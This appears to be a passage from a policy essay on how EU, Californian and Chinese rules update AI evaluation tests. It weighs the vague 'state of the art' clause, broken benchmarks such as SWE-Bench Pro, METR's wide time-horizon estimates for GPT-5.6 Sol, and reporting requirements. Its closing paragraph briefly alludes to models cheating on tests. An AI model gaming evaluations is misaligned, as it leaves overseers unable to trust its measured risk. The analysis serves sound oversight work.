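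The Code and California's SB 53 also require regular reviews. The Code itself can change too, because Article 56 of the AI Act instructs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice as appropriate, particularly when new standards emerge.

| What changes | Who changes it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library under the Chinese standard | The company | At least weekly |
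| Question bank under the Chinese standard | The company | At least monthly |
| Model Report under the EU Code | The company | Normally at least every six months for its most capable models |
| Framework under the EU Code | The company | Assessment at least yearly |
| Framework under SB 53 | The company | Review at least yearly, with 30 days to publish a material change |
| Main numbers in the Chinese output test | The state | No change between October 2023 and November 2025 |

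The Chinese question bank has the shortest timetable for updating test material, but a company can change only the questions. It can't decide that questions and answers are the wrong test for an AI agent and replace them with a simulated office. Under the EU Code, a company could make that change, and might have to if the simulated office became the state of the art.

This flexibility also lets a developer drop an inconvenient test and justify the decision as scientific progress. A regulator can make that harder by asking the developer to run the old test and its replacement on the same model and explain any difference in the results. If the new test puts the model in a lower risk tier, the developer should be able to show why the old result was wrong.

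### What counts as state of the art

The "state of the art" clause updates automatically only if people can agree on what the state of the art is. The Code's definition requires a company to look beyond established best practice but doesn't specify which new methods to trust.

SWE-Bench Pro illustrates the difficulty. For several months in 2026, a leading developer recommended it as the successor to a broken test, and a signatory could have cited that recommendation as evidence that SWE-Bench Pro was state of the art. A later audit found that about 30 percent of its tasks had been broken all along. An official's verdict on the signatory might have depended on whether the official considered what experts believed at the time or what the audit later showed.

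A state-of-the-art test can also fail to produce a usable result. METR had access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and to its unedited reasoning, yet its estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours. A developer could satisfy a duty to use the best available method and still not know which risk tier its model belonged in. The Code requires a safety margin to account for such uncertainty, but no ordinary margin would cover a range that wide.

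Appendix 3 of the Code makes the clause somewhat more specific by requiring results to be reproducible and informative outside the test setting. Researchers have begun to suggest more exact requirements. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist of eight recommendations, including defining precisely what the test measures and giving separate scores for its components. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes its own eight criteria, along with minimum values of 0.70 and 0.80 for a statistical measure of reliability, and an official could check whether results meet those minimums.

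Neither document binds developers or can replace expert judgement. *Measurement Without Validity* warns that its minimum values may become "compliance checkboxes" and that meeting them doesn't guarantee a valid test. Several graders can agree perfectly while grading the wrong thing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that harms often depend on the setting in which people use a model and on competing values, so a technical body may be unable to define safety without making political choices.

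The AI Office could build up a definition by explaining which evaluations it accepts and rejects in Model Reports. A harmonised standard could do the same with more legal force. In California, the baseline standards that Newsom's expert panel proposed would give the state a similar opportunity.

If these bodies only list approved benchmarks, they will have to revise the list about as often as legislators would have to revise a pass mark. Requirements for how to run and report a test should last longer. Officials could require developers to report results under each reasonable treatment of cheating, disclose the harness and the reasoning setting, and include tasks that the model can't have seen. Such rules would have exposed the problems with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score and ExploitBench without naming any of the three tests.
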